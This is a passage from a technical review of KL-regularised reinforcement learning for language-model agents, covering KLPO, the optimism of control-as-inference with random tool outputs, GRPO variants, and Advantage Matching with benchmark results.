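Language models also act as agents that run programs, search the web and read the results. A single attempt can take minutes, so training usually runs asynchronously. Some machines generate attempts with an old copy of the model, the sampler, while others update the current copy. The usual correction for the mismatch multiplies each update by the ratio of the current copy's probability to the sampler's. This ratio can become extreme. If the current copy makes each of 1,000 tokens 5 percent more likely than the sampler does, the ratio for the whole response is about $10^{21}$.

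Zhang avoids the ratio by using its logarithm, which in this case is about 49. His method, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), takes the sampler $\mu$ as the reference. Let $f$ be a measure of how good an outcome $y$ is in a given context. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = f(y) - c,$$

where $c$ is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the normaliser. KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the sampler's own attempts. If the data cover every outcome and the model can represent the solution, the fit recovers the target without any weighting.

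The constant $c$ is again hard to compute. Zhang treats it as a free intercept, and the best intercept for the current policy is

$$c = \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi).$$

Estimating the intercept for whole responses requires several attempts at the same prompt, because a single attempt would be compared with itself and leave no error to learn from. For single tokens, Zhang uses the sampler's advantage, which is the expected final reward after a token minus the expected final reward before it. The advantage has a mean of zero, so the intercept depends only on the two models' next-token probabilities.

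The advantages are unknown, but the method can use the attempt's final reward instead. This adds noise to the regression, yet the extra squared error doesn't depend on the current policy, so the gradient is still correct on average. The method therefore needs only one attempt per prompt and no value network.

The token-level version has a different target policy from the response-level one because it uses average rewards instead of soft values. In the puzzle, the average reward is 0.2 after a guess and 1.8 after working. After a token-level step, the model therefore begins with working 55 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent under the exact target.

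With tools, average rewards become an advantage. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, after which a tool returns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Every policy earns 0.5 on average and incurs no KL penalty, so the true value is 0.5. Exact conditioning instead gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{1 + e^{1/\lambda}}{2},$$

which is 0.62 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.93 at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 1$, the response-level target raises the chance of success to 0.73, which no choice of tokens can achieve.

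Adding a decision to Zhang's example shows the harm. If the agent chooses, at $\lambda = 0.1$, between this tool and a guaranteed reward of 0.6, with a reference that weights them equally, exact conditioning picks the tool 96 percent of the time and the fixed-dynamics solution picks it 27 percent. The optimism that Levine described for robots therefore also arises whenever an agent reads something it didn't write. Token-level KLPO isn't affected, because it averages over the tool's outputs before taking the exponential. Zhang proves these properties but leaves large-scale tests to future work.

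*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence between penalised reward and Bayesian inference for complete agent trajectories, and calls it a known result from control as inference. Its proof compares distributions over whole trajectories, so an agent can achieve the optimum only if it controls everything in those trajectories, a condition that is easy to overlook.

In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) cite Ziebart, Levine and Kappen, and derive two common training methods, direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from control as inference. GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt instead of training a value network. They find that GRPO is risk-neutral, while preference optimisation is risk-seeking to a limited degree. As background, they equate the policy conditioned on optimality with the solution of the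 penalised problem, but with random observations, the formulas they give for the two agree only in special cases.

Their own method draws small batches of stored attempts and imitates the best few in each batch, which also favours lucky attempts. The designer can limit this by keeping a larger share of each batch. On a box-pushing puzzle and a set of search tasks, the method matched GRPO without restarting the environment for repeated attempts.

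### Advantage Matching

In November 2026, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, built a training method on the log-ratio equation without first solving for the optimum. For any policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ be its own soft values, including its future KL penalties, and let $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$ be its soft advantage. They prove that

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = A^\pi(s,a)$$

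holds for every state and action only if $\pi$ is the optimal policy. The reason is much the same as in Nachum and colleagues' 2017 paper on path consistency, which they cite: the probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy's own soft values have to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

The method minimises the squared difference between the two sides. If the data come from the current policy, the gradient of this loss is the negative of the policy gradient of the penalised objective. For text, Do and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and estimate its advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, so they don't need a value network.

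They fine-tuned small open models on maths and programming problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt across six maths or five programming benchmarks. The hybrid version also learned from written solutions.

| Model | Task | Before fine-tuning | Best competing method | Advantage Matching | Hybrid version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Maths | 17.8 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
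| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths | 35.7 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | 33.6 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 60.7 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Code | 63.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 |

The competing methods were GRPO, two of its variants and, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only, a method that treats the model's logits as soft Q-values. Advantage Matching's average was one to two points higher in all five comparisons. The hybrid version had a larger gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that comparison isn't like-for-like because the hybrid had worked solutions that most of the competitors lacked.

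The theorem explains only part of this improvement. The machines generating text used a slightly older policy than the one being trained, so Do and colleagues needed a version of the loss that allowed for this difference. The version that kept the soft advantage averaged 41.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, barely above the best competitor's 41.2. The version used for the results in the table replaces the soft advantage with an ordinary one, the reward minus its average, which drops the KL penalty from that side of the equation.

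The temperature was also only 0.001, and a correct answer was worth two thirds of a point. Under the exact target distribution, the odds of a correct answer over an equally well-formatted wrong one would be $e^{667}$ times the odds under the pretrained model. Models that still failed more than half of the maths problems were far from that distribution, so the benchmarks test the direction of the updates, not the policy they would converge to.
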